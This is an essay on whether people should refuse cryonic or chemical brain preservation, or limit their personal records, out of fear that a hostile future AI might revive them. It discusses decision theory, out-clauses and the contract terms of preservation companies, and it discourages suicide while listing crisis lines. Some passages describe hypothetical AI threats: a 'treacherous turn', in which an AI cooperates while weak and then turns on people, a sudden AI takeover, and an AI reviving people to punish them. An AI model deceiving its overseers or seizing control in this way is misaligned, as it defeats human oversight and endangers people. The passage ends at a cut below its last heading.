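# Whether it is rational to make oneself unrecoverable to a hostile future AI

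## The question and the ideas behind it

Some people who follow artificial intelligence worry that after they die, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, might bring them back and make them suffer. It might repair a preserved brain, or build a working model of the person from records such as letters, recordings and messages. Both count as recovery, and neither is possible today. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov describe every route they know of and find none possible at present, though they think many could become so.

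The question is whether it is rational to make oneself unrecoverable in advance. One answer is to prevent recovery, on the grounds that ruling out a terrible second life is worth giving up a slim hope of a good one. The other is to stay recoverable and wait, because a good future may come and the choice to become unrecoverable cannot be undone. The choice is hard partly because benign revival (recovery by those who wish the person well) and hostile revival (recovery by those who harm the person or do not care) would probably rely on the same technology. Turchin and Chernyakov expect powerful AI to play the main role in any revival, and a cruel AI could read any brain that a kind one could.

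"Making oneself unrecoverable" can mean refusing preservation after a natural death, limiting the records one leaves, leaving instructions on when preservation should end, or ending one's life. Discussions tend to conflate these four acts. The published defenders of refusal argue for an ordinary burial or cremation after a natural death. Ending one's life does not follow from their arguments. It gives up a life without preventing recovery, because the records a person has left remain, and anyone who does not want their brain preserved can decline preservation and go on living.

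If this subject frightens you, or if you are thinking about suicide, please talk to someone now. In the United States, you can call or text the 988 Lifeline at 988 at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, you can call Samaritans free on 116 123, day or night. Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.

### Four different acts

Nearly everyone already refuses preservation by doing nothing, mostly without thinking about it. Preservation means keeping a brain or a whole body after legal death, either at very low temperature (cryonics) or by chemical fixation, in the hope of later recovery. It costs $80,000 or more, which customers usually cover with life insurance, according to the philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*. He says that hundreds of people are in cold storage and thousands more intend to follow.

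The clearest statement from someone who deliberately refused cryonics is Luke Muehlhauser's comment *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?* (2013) on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. He suspected that cost and hassle might be putting him off, so he imagined that cryonics was free and required only a ten-question online form. He still would not sign up, and would ask for cremation, because he had a strong aversion to waking in a worse-than-death future that he could not escape. He allowed that cryonics may be reasonable for people who fear death more than he does, or who have good grounds to expect the better futures, and that his own model might contain a basic error. His argument concerns only what happens to his body after he dies, and he does not argue for dying sooner. Story, who is more cautious, disputes one popular argument for cryonics, that the customer has nothing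 to lose, but takes no position on whether a person can be justified in choosing it.

Limiting records is a response to the other route to recovery, in which a powerful AI could rebuild a person from the data they left behind. Several writers have proposed this under the names "digital immortality" and "indirect mind uploading". Someone who disliked the prospect might keep fewer diaries, close old accounts and decline to train a chatbot on their own messages. People already do such things for privacy. Turchin and Chernyakov advise the opposite. Because nobody has settled what personal identity consists in, they would preserve as much as possible of anything that might bear on it. One person's caution may not change much, because friends, employers and companies hold much of the record of anyone's life.

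People who want a chance at recovery, but only on certain conditions, can leave instructions on when their preservation should end. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, a 2015 post on the same forum, calls such an instruction an "out-clause". Before death, a person writes down the circumstances in which they would want their preservation to stop, and the organisation holding the body ends it if those circumstances arise. According to the post, this would not deal with every bad outcome, and nothing brings the risk to zero. An out-clause also depends on someone who foresees the trouble and still has custody of the body when it arrives. Story points out that storage may last through long periods of social and technological change, and that the original custodian may not last as long.

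Suicide differs from the other choices because it cannot be reconsidered. A person can refuse preservation, delete old messages or write an out-clause, then live for another fifty years and change their mind about most of it. Suicide also would not achieve what a frightened person wants from it. Messages would stay on servers, and friends would keep their photographs and memories. An ordinary funeral leaves no preserved brain, whatever the age at which a person dies naturally, so dying earlier adds no protection. Not wanting preservation is therefore no reason to die, since suicide would end a life without making the person any safer from a remote and disputed danger.

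### Ulysses at the mast, and the shredded files

Closing off recovery resembles a precommitment, which is a choice made now to bind or remove a later choice because of the effect that will have. The standard example comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*, and the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc retells it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2026). As Ulysses and his crew are about to leave Circe's island, she warns him about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive it. He stops his men's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to hold their course whatever he does later. When he hears the song, he struggles to get free, but his men sail on.

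Pelc likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to keep him tied up or the one straining at the ropes. The same puzzle arises when a person refuses preservation today, because they overrule a later self who might have been very glad to be alive after a benign revival.

The social theorist Jon Elster (2009), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, uses "self-binding" as another word for precommitment, and the philosopher Bruno Verbeek spells out Elster's definition in terms of options. Let $A$ be the set of things an agent could do at some later time if she did nothing now, and let $B$ be the set that remains if she acts. She has committed herself when

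$$B \subsetneq A,$$

which means that everything in $B$ was already in $A$ and at least one option has gone. For Ulysses, $A$ contains "sail home" and "go to the Sirens", and the ropes leave only the first.

Refusing preservation fits this definition loosely at best. The definition concerns the agent's own options, whereas burial mostly removes the options of other people or machines that might have revived the agent. So it helps to distinguish binding one's own conduct from removing what an opponent could use.

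Binding one's own conduct can serve two purposes, which two economists wrote about independently in the mid-1950s. Robert Strotz wrote about people who, like Ulysses, protect their present plans from a short-sighted later self. Thomas Schelling wrote about bargaining, in which a general might burn the bridges behind his own army. The army can no longer retreat, so the threat to stand and fight becomes believable, but the general gains from this only if the enemy notices.

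By contrast, embassy staff who shred their files before a hostile army arrives are removing something the army could use, not binding themselves to a course of action. The shredding works whatever the army wants, and even if the army never learns of it, but it fails if there are copies elsewhere.

Closing off recovery is mostly like the shredding. This matters because hostile revival could have two different motives. An AI that hoped to influence people by threatening them would have to care how they respond, so a settled policy of ignoring threats, which binds one's own conduct, could remove its reason to threaten. But Story's leading example involves no threat. He imagines future humans or a superintelligent AI studying a revived person as a rare source of knowledge about the past, with no compunction about the harm. The person's resolve would not affect such a reviver, but the lack of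 a preserved brain might, and ordinary burial or cremation after a natural death already leaves no preserved brain.

The comparison with Ulysses fails in other ways too. A goddess had told him what lay ahead, and nobody has comparable knowledge of future AI. His ropes were temporary, while cremation is permanent. He also had himself tied up to stay alive and get home, so the story does not support ending one's life. That would destroy what the ropes were meant to protect and leave the person's records unchanged.

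### Superintelligence, the singularity and s-risks

In the usual account of how a superintelligence would arise, as Turchin and Chernyakov describe it, AI becomes able to improve itself and then increases its own power by many orders of magnitude. Writers call this an intelligence explosion, or the singularity, and often use "after the singularity" loosely for whatever world comes next. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest in the same survey that, even if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, a much greater capacity to handle data could still drive the progress in nanotechnology and brain science that recovery would need.

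An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far. It differs from the risk of human extinction, which might leave nobody to suffer, and suffering on this scale can occur even in a future that is good for most of those in it. A future with $10^{35}$ happy beings and $10^{25}$ miserable ones would have ten billion happy beings for every miserable one and would still contain enough suffering to count. The suffering could come from malice, or from indifference, as when it is a by-product of an economic process that nobody has a reason to stop.

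An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a vast scale, so one person's hostile revival is not one, however bad it is for that person. The two are related because a future in which vast numbers of minds are mistreated is also one in which a revived person might fare badly. People who work on s-risks try to lower them for everyone, largely by influencing how AI develops, and an individual's funeral arrangements do not affect those risks.

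### From Fedorov to the present debate

The hope of raising the dead by technical means is older than computers. Turchin and Chernyakov trace it to the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who suggested in a 1903 work that people could resurrect the dead by collecting their atoms. Fedorov thought of this as a duty that the living owe their ancestors, so he imagined the dead being revived by their own descendants.

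Robert Ettinger, a university physics instructor, later made the first serious proposal for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Story also credits him with the argument that its advocates have repeated ever since. Ettinger reasoned that the frozen would at worst stay dead, as they would have in the grave, and that the chance to live again was worth taking even at slender odds. This argument allows only two outcomes, neither of them worse than death. The case for refusing preservation starts by adding a third outcome that is worse.

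Over the following decades, other writers described recovery as less dependent on a frozen body. Ralph Merkle argued in 1992 that a person is gone only at information-theoretic death, the point at which nobody could infer the structures of memory and character from what remains, even in principle. Paul Almond, Martine Rothblatt and Ray Kurzweil took up the idea of rebuilding people from their traces. The physicist Frank Tipler went furthest, proposing that a superintelligence at the end of the universe will resurrect everybody by simulating all possible humans. If he were right, a person's own arrangements would make no difference, but his proposal is among the most speculative in the literature.

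Nearly all of these authors imagined revival as a good thing. The hostile version reached a wide audience through LessWrong, where in July 2010 a user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had known of it and not helped to create it. Other users broadly rejected the argument, which became known as Roko's basilisk. The site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, and the ban attracted far more attention than the post had.

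The discussion of preservation on the forum was calmer. Muehlhauser's March 2013 comment put him at odds with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had both argued for signing up for cryonics. Two years later, the out-clause post named him and the writer Julia Galef as people who had turned cryonics down for fear of a bad revival, and asked what might reassure them. Another reply was that refusal backfires, because only an AI that ignored people's wishes would revive someone who had refused.

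Academic philosophers came to the subject late. Tena Thau (2020) argued that governments might fund cryonics, encourage it or even require it, but said the most serious objection to her proposal was that revivers might inflict suffering. In *Cryonics*, a short piece for the Prindle Institute's website, Story (2022) answered a colleague, Richard Gibson, who had compared cryonics to Pascal's wager. Story's longer paper followed in the journal *Bioethics* in 2024. In it he called the feared outcome the trap situation, meaning a life that has permanently stopped being worth living and that the person cannot leave. He wrote that a few authors had noticed the possibility before, but that as far as he knew no one in the philosophical literature had explicitly used it against Ettinger's argument.

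## The case for refusing preservation after death

Muehlhauser began his 2013 comment with a rough model in which everyone is dead in most futures, so it makes no difference whether anyone preserved his brain. A tiny fraction of futures are better than that and a tiny fraction are worse. He could not tell which fraction was larger, or how much more likely revival was in the better futures than in the worse ones.

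The probability of each kind of future and the chance of being revived in it are separate unknowns. Let $b$ and $w$ be the probabilities of a better and a worse future, and let $r_b$ and $r_w$ be the chances that someone would revive a preserved person in each. The person's chance of a good second life is then $b \times r_b$, and the chance of a bad one is $w \times r_w$. A better future could be far more likely than a worse one and still contain few revivals, if the people in it had little interest in the frozen dead, while whoever controlled the worse future could have a strong reason to want a person from the past.

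Muehlhauser had no estimate of either, so he went by what he feared. Reading the Stoics, ancient philosophers who taught calm acceptance of death, had made him less afraid of death, which is different from wanting to die. The thought of a terrible life he could not escape still troubled him a great deal.

Muehlhauser would decline preservation because he cares what a second life would be like, so he does not fit Yudkowsky's claim that people who do not sign up have stopped believing that human life, including their own, has value. But not knowing the size of the two small probabilities in his model does not by itself favour cremation. Muehlhauser acknowledged that someone who accepted the same model but dreaded death more could reasonably sign up.

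### Ettinger's argument as a bet

Many advocates of cryonics think there is no need to compare the small chances, because a customer has nothing to lose. Ettinger reasoned this way, and Story calls it the standard argument. The Cryonics Institute, one of the main providers, promotes Ettinger's book, and the anthropologist Tiffany Romain found that people in cryonics communities often take a "why not?" approach. The bioethicist David Shaw has compared the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is small. Shaw reasons that if technology could extend a life indefinitely, the benefit of revival is "virtually infinite".

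Story restates the argument in the language of game theory. One option weakly dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in at least one case. In symbols, with $u$ for how well things go for the person and $s$ for the way the future turns out, preservation weakly dominates refusal if

$$u(\text{preserve}, s) \geq u(\text{refuse}, s) \text{ for every } s,$$

and the left side is strictly greater for at least one $s$. In the table below, staying dead counts as 0, a good second life is worth some positive amount $G$, and a trap situation costs some positive amount $T$.

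| What happens after a natural death | Preservation | Burial or cremation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody revives the person | 0 | 0 |
| Someone revives them into a good life | $G$ | 0 |
| Someone revives them into a trap situation | $-T$ | 0 |

If only the first two rows are possible, as Ettinger assumed, preservation is weakly dominant, so even a person who thinks revival has one chance in a million should sign up. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, since critics of cryonics mostly object that it is very unlikely to work.

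The value of zero assigned to a preserved person who is never revived leaves out what preservation costs. Someone who paid for preservation and is never revived has done worse than someone who did not pay. There is also some reason to think that preservation disrupts mourning, and a customer might reasonably mind doing that to their family. Advocates treat such drawbacks as trivial, like a few dollars spent on a ticket that could win trillions. Story grants this for the sake of argument, because he wants to show that the argument for preservation fails even if preservation is free. Muehlhauser's imaginary free form served a similar purpose.

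### How one trap breaks the argument

A life counts as a trap situation only if it has permanently stopped being worth living, so a long bad period that someone recovers from does not count. One of Story's present-day examples is people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and untreatable depression.

Once revival into a trap is a real possibility, preservation is no longer weakly dominant, because it could turn out worse than refusal. Refusal does not dominate either, because it does worse whenever revival would have been good. The chooser has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, a comparison Muehlhauser found he could not make. Story points out that a stock objection to Pascal's wager has the same structure. The objection is that believing in God for the sake of the reward might itself send a person to hell.

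Story sets aside possibilities that he considers idle or too mild to matter. Logically, any imaginable trap would be enough to make the case, but it is just as easy to imagine a power that punishes people for refusing preservation. One of his examples is that we live in a computer simulation whose operators plan to punish cryonics customers for billions of years. He says that we can ignore this because no available evidence supports it. He also sets aside a botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before a final death. That could happen, but it is so close to never waking up that it hardly changes the bet.

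Story considers two traps live possibilities. In the first, his leading example, researchers harm a revived person to learn about the past. He takes this seriously because intelligent beings do sometimes harm others when it is useful to them. In the second, a technology company runs a copy of the person's mind in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed. The person finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company will not let its profitable residents end their lives, so the person lives through 500,000 years while 50 years pass outside. Story supports this second example by noting that many respectable views in the philosophy of mind allow for uploading, and that greedy companies already run virtual worlds that some people find unbearably tedious.

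This evidence supports the parts of the scenario more than the whole. Greedy companies exist and minds may be copyable, but a company would also have to upload a frozen mind from this century, find it profitable and hold it for fifty years against its will, and each extra condition makes the outcome less likely. Story can accept this, because his objection does not depend on any particular probability. It defeats the claim that a customer has nothing to lose, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to be preserved.

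His 2022 article included two scenarios that require no ill will. In one, preservation damages the brain beyond repair, and advanced medicine then keeps the revived person alive for centuries with severe dementia. In the other, the person cannot adjust to a radically unfamiliar society, which prohibits suicide and can enforce the ban. These are more plausible than cruel researchers because they require only imperfect technology or well-meant laws. Commenters on *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* suggested other risks. One pointed out that someone has to be the first person on whom revival is tried. Another worried about an AI that its makers had only partly succeeded in making friendly, which would take an interest in people's condition but not in a way they would like.

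### Kind revivers and careful custodians

Ettinger foresaw that some revived people might dislike the future. He wrote that they could end their lives or go back into the freezer, and be no worse off than if they had never signed up. This reply covers many disappointing futures, but not a trap, which by definition leaves the person without that choice. Story adds that a revived person could be deeply miserable and free to die, but still unwilling to do it. Preservation could then leave them worse off even without a trap.

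A more hopeful reply is that a society able to revive the dead would probably also be morally advanced, and would not revive anyone into a trap. Forum users have similarly argued that societies with more technology tend to be better places to live. Story answers that this may be true but nobody can be certain of it, and that traps can arise despite good intentions. For example, a virtual world might forbid suicide to protect its residents. The rule could help nearly everyone and still harm a revived person, who would probably be very different from the average resident.

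That is enough to answer anyone who claims that traps are impossible, but it is a weaker answer to someone who claims only that they are unlikely. A decent society able to repair a frozen brain could probably also do a lot for dementia or depression, and it could make an exception to a protective rule if it saw the rule hurting someone. Moral progress would make most of these traps rarer, even if it could not rule them out.

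But the revivers may not be typical of their time. One forum user argued that a benign society might revive people for their own sake, when convenient, whereas a more selfish one might see them as a precious commodity. The selfish society would have a stronger motive to revive people, and might worry less about brain damage as long as they were still useful. In Muehlhauser's model, $r_w$ could therefore be higher than $r_b$ even if most advanced societies are kind. Defenders of preservation reply that such a society could create new workers or new minds more easily than it could repair old ones. This reply works well against stories about forced labour, but less well against Story's researchers, because a newly made mind would have no memories of the twenty-first century.

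Cryonics organisations would say they would never revive a customer into a trap. Story doubts this promise is worth much, because revival technology is very unlikely to arrive while anyone now making the promise is alive.

An out-clause, a written instruction to end preservation if things start to go badly, would help with dangers that develop slowly. The replies to *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* describe several ways it could fail. The organisation might misread the instruction, or a new law might forbid it to act. An AI might also take control too quickly for anyone to respond, and the worst revivers would presumably ignore the person's wishes. One commenter thought that people who worry about a terrible revival should simply not sign up, but planned to take the chance and compared the frightening scenarios to fairy tales coming true.

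### More time for something to go wrong

Forum users have also made an argument for refusal that does not depend on any particular trap. A person who chooses burial is exposed to whatever happens in the world for the rest of their natural life, while preservation extends that exposure at least until revival becomes possible. This gives an inescapable bad future longer to arrive, so preservation raises the chance of ending up in one, even if the chance is tiny either way. The forum user who made this argument most clearly admitted that the size of the difference was debatable. The person they were answering, who thought fear of bad futures was a poor reason to refuse cryonics, agreed that preservation raises the chance.

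A revived person would probably remain exposed for a long time, because a society that could repair a frozen brain could probably also greatly extend life.

The $L$ years appear in both totals, so the argument applies only to what happens after a natural death and gives no reason to shorten those years. They are the person's actual life, including everything they value in it and time to get help when things are bad and to change their mind. Ending that life early would also leave their records in place.

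The argument is weaker than it looks, because a preserved person experiences nothing. A dictatorship that rises and falls while they are in storage does them no harm. The danger depends on the state of the world when revival becomes possible and on who has custody of the body by then. A frozen body also needs regular supplies of liquid nitrogen. A long war or a general collapse would probably interrupt them, and the person would stay dead. Much of the extra danger would therefore prevent revival. The main worry is a change, such as a sudden takeover by an AI, that leaves the storage intact but puts it under hostile control.

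The same $R$ years also give a good future more time to arrive. Preservation raises the chance of both a bad revival and a good one, so a person still has to compare Muehlhauser's two slivers. If an AI could rebuild people from their records, burial would remove only one route to recovery.

### Whether a good future would be good for this person

The value $G$ in the table is also open to doubt. Story's second objection to the standard argument uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience. Through such an experience, people learn what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and what they care about changes. Having a first child is the usual example. Someone without children does not know in enough detail what being a parent is like. They may want to travel the world, but that is a poor guide to whether they would be glad to have a child, because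 parenthood may change how much travel matters to them.

Waking up in the distant future would probably be transformative as well. Story compares asking whether revival would benefit us to asking someone in 400 BCE whether they would benefit from living in the United States today. They might well benefit, but they would know too little about the place, and about how living there would change them, to judge with any confidence. Likewise, people today probably know too little to give revival a definite positive value.

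The familiar worry that revived people would struggle like refugees in a strange country predicts that life in the future would be hard. Story instead doubts that anyone can confidently predict whether it would be. His doubt therefore doesn't directly support refusal, and it weakens some of his own examples. The example of the cruel researchers still holds, because severe pain is bad for almost anyone. But whether a virtual world is unbearably tedious depends partly on a person's tastes, which revival might change. People also adapt more than they expect to. One commenter on *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* remarked that many of our ancestors were born into conditions we might call worse than death, and generally made a go of their lives.

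Story allows that revival might not be transformative. Even if it is, choosing it can be rational, because a person can want to find out what a new kind of life is like and who they would become in it. Ethnographic studies suggest that many cryonics customers are curious about the future in this way. But curiosity differs from the motive in the standard argument, which assumes that a revived person would be better off.

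### From "safer" to "better"

In 2022 Story concluded that refusing preservation was arguably the safer and better option. He compared the decision to choosing between a bet that can neither win nor lose and one with unknown chances of winning or losing unknown amounts. He accepted that cryonics makes sense for people so afraid of not existing that they would take a chance on any sort of future life, but he thought that preference unreasonable.

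If preservation is the only route to revival, refusing it is certainly safer. Showing that it is also better requires a further principle, such as always choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Hardly anyone follows that principle, which would rule out most car journeys and much surgery. Without it, there is no reason to favour either choice, because we don't know how likely a good revival or a hostile one is, or how good or bad each would be.

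Story made a more modest claim in 2024, that people who are highly averse to risk may find cryonics unappealing. He wrote that its advocates can no longer dismiss doubts about whether it will work, because the odds matter once there is something to lose. Cryonics could still be a good risky bet, but someone would have to show that traps are unlikely compared with good outcomes, and he suspects that nobody can do this at present. He takes no overall position, and says that signing up may be prudent for people who want adventure or knowledge, or who are driven by ambition or hope. He considers only the customer's own interests and leaves out the possibility of a spiritual afterlife.

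A person who decides to refuse preservation after reading Story's paper is therefore adding their own judgement, as Muehlhauser did, that avoiding a small chance of a terrible second life matters more to them than keeping a small chance of a good one. People can reasonably disagree about that, and refusing takes nothing away from their current life.

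## The case for staying recoverable and waiting

Anyone who refuses preservation gives up whatever good future might have revived them. *You Only Live Twice* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asks readers to consider the Middle Ages when judging how good that future could be. People once accepted slavery and the deaths of infants as normal, and most people now find both intolerable. We also think medieval peasants deserved better treatment than they would have thought to ask for. Yudkowsky hopes that people in the future will see us the same way, and will value our lives more than we dare to. He adds that someone who has been hurt enough may be unable to imagine healing, which would make an exhausted or unhappy person a poor judge of a future that could help them. This history is better evidence against fears of cruel future people than against fears of a hostile AI, which might not inherit any of that moral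 progress.

The possible gain is large. Thau argues that the moral reason to promote cryonics may be many times stronger than the usual reasons for extending lives. But doctors tend to doubt that revival will happen. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reported a survey in which 27.9% of physicians found it plausible that preservation could eventually allow some form of revival, and 47.0% found it implausible. According to the Cryonics Society's summary of a 2026 essay by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, he cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival. The doctors' answers are compatible, since a doctor who gives revival a 25% chance could well call it implausible. These figures concern only whether revival will work, not whether the revivers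 would be kind.

Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks preservation could make a hostile future less likely. If dying people had a plausible way of reaching future medicine, people would feel less pressure to race towards superintelligence in search of cures. That would help everyone, preserved or not. But this would require far more trust in preservation than exists today, so it is a weak reason for any one person to sign up.

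### What a later choice is worth

Another argument for staying recoverable does not depend on optimism. When a choice is irreversible and better information may arrive later, one has a reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later "option value".

Suppose a town has to decide whether to keep or demolish a disused railway station. The line is equally likely to reopen or stay closed. If it reopens, keeping the station will gain the town 10. If it stays closed, the town will lose 10 by keeping the station. Deciding today to keep the station for good is worth zero on average, and so is demolishing it. If the town can wait until it knows whether the line will reopen, it gains 10 half the time and avoids the loss the other half, for an average of 5.

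More generally, let $X$ be the unknown value of keeping something, and count getting rid of it as zero. Then

$$E[\max(X, 0)] \geq \max(E[X], 0),$$

where $E$ means the average over everything that might happen. The left side is the value of deciding once $X$ is known, the right side is the value of deciding now, and the gap between them is the option value. Greater uncertainty tends to widen the gap. On this view, Muehlhauser's inability to compare his two small chances was a reason to keep the choice open. Waiting usually costs something and the information may never arrive, so an irreversible choice can still be right, but it needs a stronger reason than a choice one can take back.

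A living person can sign up for preservation later, or cancel after signing up. Option value therefore gives a healthy person little reason to hurry into either decision, although an accident could take the choice away and life insurance usually costs more with age. Cremation makes the decision final. Option value weighs far more heavily against ending one's life, which would give up all the years in which a person could learn more, get help or change their mind, and would not erase their records.

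A revived person in a decent future could also choose whether to go on living, with much better information than anyone has now. Andy McKenzie, who proposed the out-clause in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, made this point in a follow-up on the same forum. He expects that in most futures revived people would keep control over whether their lives continue, so it would be worth at least seeing what the world is like. But a person in storage can't learn or decide anything, so someone else has to hold that option for them until they are revived.

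### Why revive someone only to use them?

McKenzie then turns to futures in which a revived person has no such control. A common fear is being revived for forced labour, which he thinks would make no economic sense. A society that could revive a preserved person could almost certainly extend life indefinitely and create new people at low cost. If it wanted slaves, creating them would be cheaper than reviving preserved people through a complicated process that might fail. He makes a similar argument about a malevolent AI, which could create minds better suited to its purposes, or even simulate all possible minds.

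McKenzie's argument works only if a new mind could supply what the reviver wants, so it fails when the reviver wants a particular person, as with Story's researchers. A commenter on McKenzie's first post was most worried about an AI or a civilisation that decided to punish people from the past for their sins. Views about who deserves punishment keep changing, and a new mind would not have done whatever the punishers objected to. Another commenter thought that a society with no interest in the dead might revive them only after a disaster had cut its population. McKenzie's argument is stronger in this case, because making new people would still take fewer resources.

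Copying is a harder problem for him. Recovering one preserved brain may be expensive, but if recovery means scanning the brain and running it as software, each further copy costs almost nothing. One commenter imagined a future in which anyone could download the scans, and copies could suffer without anyone wanting them to. Children would run them while learning to use the software, and companies would use them to test poker programs or rank web pages.

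The value of preserved brains as workers depends largely on which technology comes first. If engineers can build capable minds from scratch before anyone can scan and run a preserved brain, old brains will have little value as workers. Robin Hanson has argued that AI could instead develop out of scanned human brains, in which case the scans might be the cheapest minds available. So far, minds built from scratch look more likely to come first, because AI systems already do useful work and nobody can run a human brain as software.

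The possibility Hanson describes also helped change one commenter's mind. The commenter first called hostile revival absurd, arguing that most possible AIs would not care about people and would sooner reuse the storage site than revive anyone in it. They withdrew this after reading the replies, because an AI that grew out of human brains, or one controlled by hostile people, might take more interest in us. They no longer knew how likely such a future was, but still did not think it meant that nobody should sign up.

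### The risks of an ordinary life

McKenzie also argues that people already live with this kind of risk, since a takeover could happen during their natural lives and come too quickly for anyone to respond. He considers such events extremely unlikely, and thinks that with suitable instructions the risk after preservation is close to the risk over a normal lifespan. Preservation would then add to the existing risk, but people plan careers and have children without thinking about it, so he suggests that they can tolerate more of it than they realise.

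In reply to the objection that a living person has more control than a person in storage, McKenzie argues that a head injury, a coma or a degenerative disease can remove that control for decades while much of the person's memory and character survives. These periods could become longer if medicine slows ageing.

McKenzie relies on revealed preference, the economists' method of inferring what people want from what they choose. But people's choices may not be rational, and booking a holiday doesn't show that someone accepts the risk of hostile revival if they have never considered it. Advocates sometimes go further and guess at choices that nobody has made. One commenter on *You Only Live Twice* was almost certain that most people who reject cryonics would accept a painful and expensive cancer treatment with a low chance of success. Another, who was considering cryonics, said they would refuse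 the treatment.

Even if people had knowingly accepted the risk in ordinary life, it would not follow that they should accept it in storage. Life already contains things they value, whereas preservation offers only a chance of more. A person can therefore consistently accept a tiny risk to go on living and decline a similar risk to be preserved. For the same reason, McKenzie's comparison is not an argument against living, and he urged readers not to end their lives out of fear of these futures.

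Another forum user explained why the risk comes up for cryonics and not for everyday decisions. Advocates of cryonics ask people to take an unlikely benefit seriously, and anyone who does has to count unlikely harms as well. We do not usually consider such small chances when we ask whether an ordinary life is good.

That seems right to me as a reply to revealed preference, but McKenzie's comparison still defeats an absolute rule.

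A reader of *You Only Live Twice* wrote that even a small chance of waking in a horrible world was reason enough not to sign up for preservation, whatever the possible gain. Hardly anyone applies that standard to the rest of life, so a person who refuses preservation has to argue instead that its added risk outweighs what it offers.

### Instructions to stop, and dangers that come too fast

The case for waiting is stronger if preservation can end when things start to go wrong. McKenzie's examples of warning signs include a brutal government that seems likely to take over the world, and an AI, built by someone cruel, that has begun seizing foreign cities. He suspects that in most such cases the organisation would end preservation out of compassion, even without instructions.

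An early reply to McKenzie's first post treated the out-clause as a request not to be revived, which the worst revivers would ignore. McKenzie replied that he meant custodians to act on earlier signs, before anyone hostile reached the body. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agreed that this would help but pointed out that many bad futures would arrive too quickly for custodians to act. For example, an AI might make a "treacherous turn", cooperating with people while it was weak and turning on them once it was strong.

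A little algebra shows how much depends on speed. Let $g$ be the chance of a good revival and $h$ the chance of a bad one, with $G$ and $T$ for the gain and the loss as before. Suppose that custodians notice the danger and act in time in a share $c$ of the cases that would otherwise end in a bad revival. Suppose also that they end preservation by mistake in a share $f$ of the cases that would have ended well. Preservation with an out-clause is then worth

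$$g(1 - f)G - h(1 - c)T,$$

compared with $gG - hT$ without one. The clause improves the bet by $hcT - gfG$. If custodians caught every danger and never acted on a false alarm, the possible loss would vanish, and Ettinger would be right that a customer has nothing to lose except the price. Tomasik's objection is that $c$ is less than 1. It is probably lowest for a sudden AI takeover, which is the danger that worries people most in this debate.

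McKenzie answered that a sudden disaster could also catch people while they are alive. That is true, but it does not make $c$ any larger, and preservation still extends the risk through the years in storage. Tomasik's objection therefore still applies to those years, though its importance depends on how likely such a takeover is and whether the AI would have any use for preserved brains.

A false alarm could also trigger a condition for ending preservation. One commenter objected that such a condition gives up the chance to wait out a bad period, and recommended postponing revival until things improved. The commenter thought that if they never did, people would most likely forget the bodies and switch off the storage. Another gave the deliberately silly example of a nuclear war after which everybody was telekinetic, for which nobody could have written sensible instructions in advance. Both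 are option-value arguments against the out-clause itself. They suggest requesting delay wherever possible, and an irreversible end only when the custodian is about to lose control.

The instructions would be hard to write, because people thousands of years from now might be unable to read them and vague wording could give a corrupt custodian an excuse. One commenter doubted that anyone with only a hazy idea of the future could give informed consent to ending their preservation. Someone replied that knowing the probabilities should be enough, and was told that nobody knows them.

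### What preservation organisations promise

Nectome, an Oregon company that preserves brains with chemical fixation and cold, described a plan in 2026 similar to McKenzie's idea. It intends to record each client's preferences and to offer cremation if it expects to lose control of the people in its care. About half of the people its founder has asked want cremation in that case or under some other condition, while the other half want to stay preserved whatever happens. Some clients might prefer that custody pass to a relative or another organisation.

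The offer covers severe disruptions, such as a law that confiscates the bodies, but not a merger with a company that promised to respect the same wishes. For clients who want to remain preserved, Nectome might, as its last act, bury them in permafrost at an undisclosed place, hoping that someone will care later.

Nectome hopes its clients will then face only the same very sudden dangers as everyone alive today. This resembles McKenzie's answer to Tomasik and has the same weakness. The company also has a commercial interest in reassuring customers and has not yet had to keep such a promise through a crisis.

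Members of Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, have much less say under an archived set of its forms. The forms are undated, so the current terms may differ. The *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* lets members choose whether to preserve the whole body or only the head and brain, whether Alcor should go ahead if there is severe damage, and how to handle publicity and spare funds. It has no section for setting conditions on revival or naming dangers that should end preservation.

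Under its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor makes good-faith efforts to follow members' choices but keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether it does. Except in cases of wilful misconduct, it may end someone's preservation regardless of their stated preferences. It may also transfer them to an organisation with different policies, whose good faith it does not guarantee. A member can request a special clause, but the request counts only if an authorised officer accepts it in writing.

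Most of Alcor's safeguards address the opposite worry, that preservation might end too soon. Members can name people or organisations who may want to help them stay preserved. If Alcor can no longer afford to store someone and cannot find another organisation to do it, it gives those contacts 90 days' notice before it stops. That notice period suits a funding crisis much better than a sudden AI takeover.

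Under Alcor's terms, a living member can cancel at any time by registered letter, with two witnesses who confirm that the member is competent and under no pressure. A lawyer or agent cannot cancel on the member's behalf. So a member can lose the option to withdraw while still alive, if illness takes away the capacity to decide.

### Is refusal only loss aversion?

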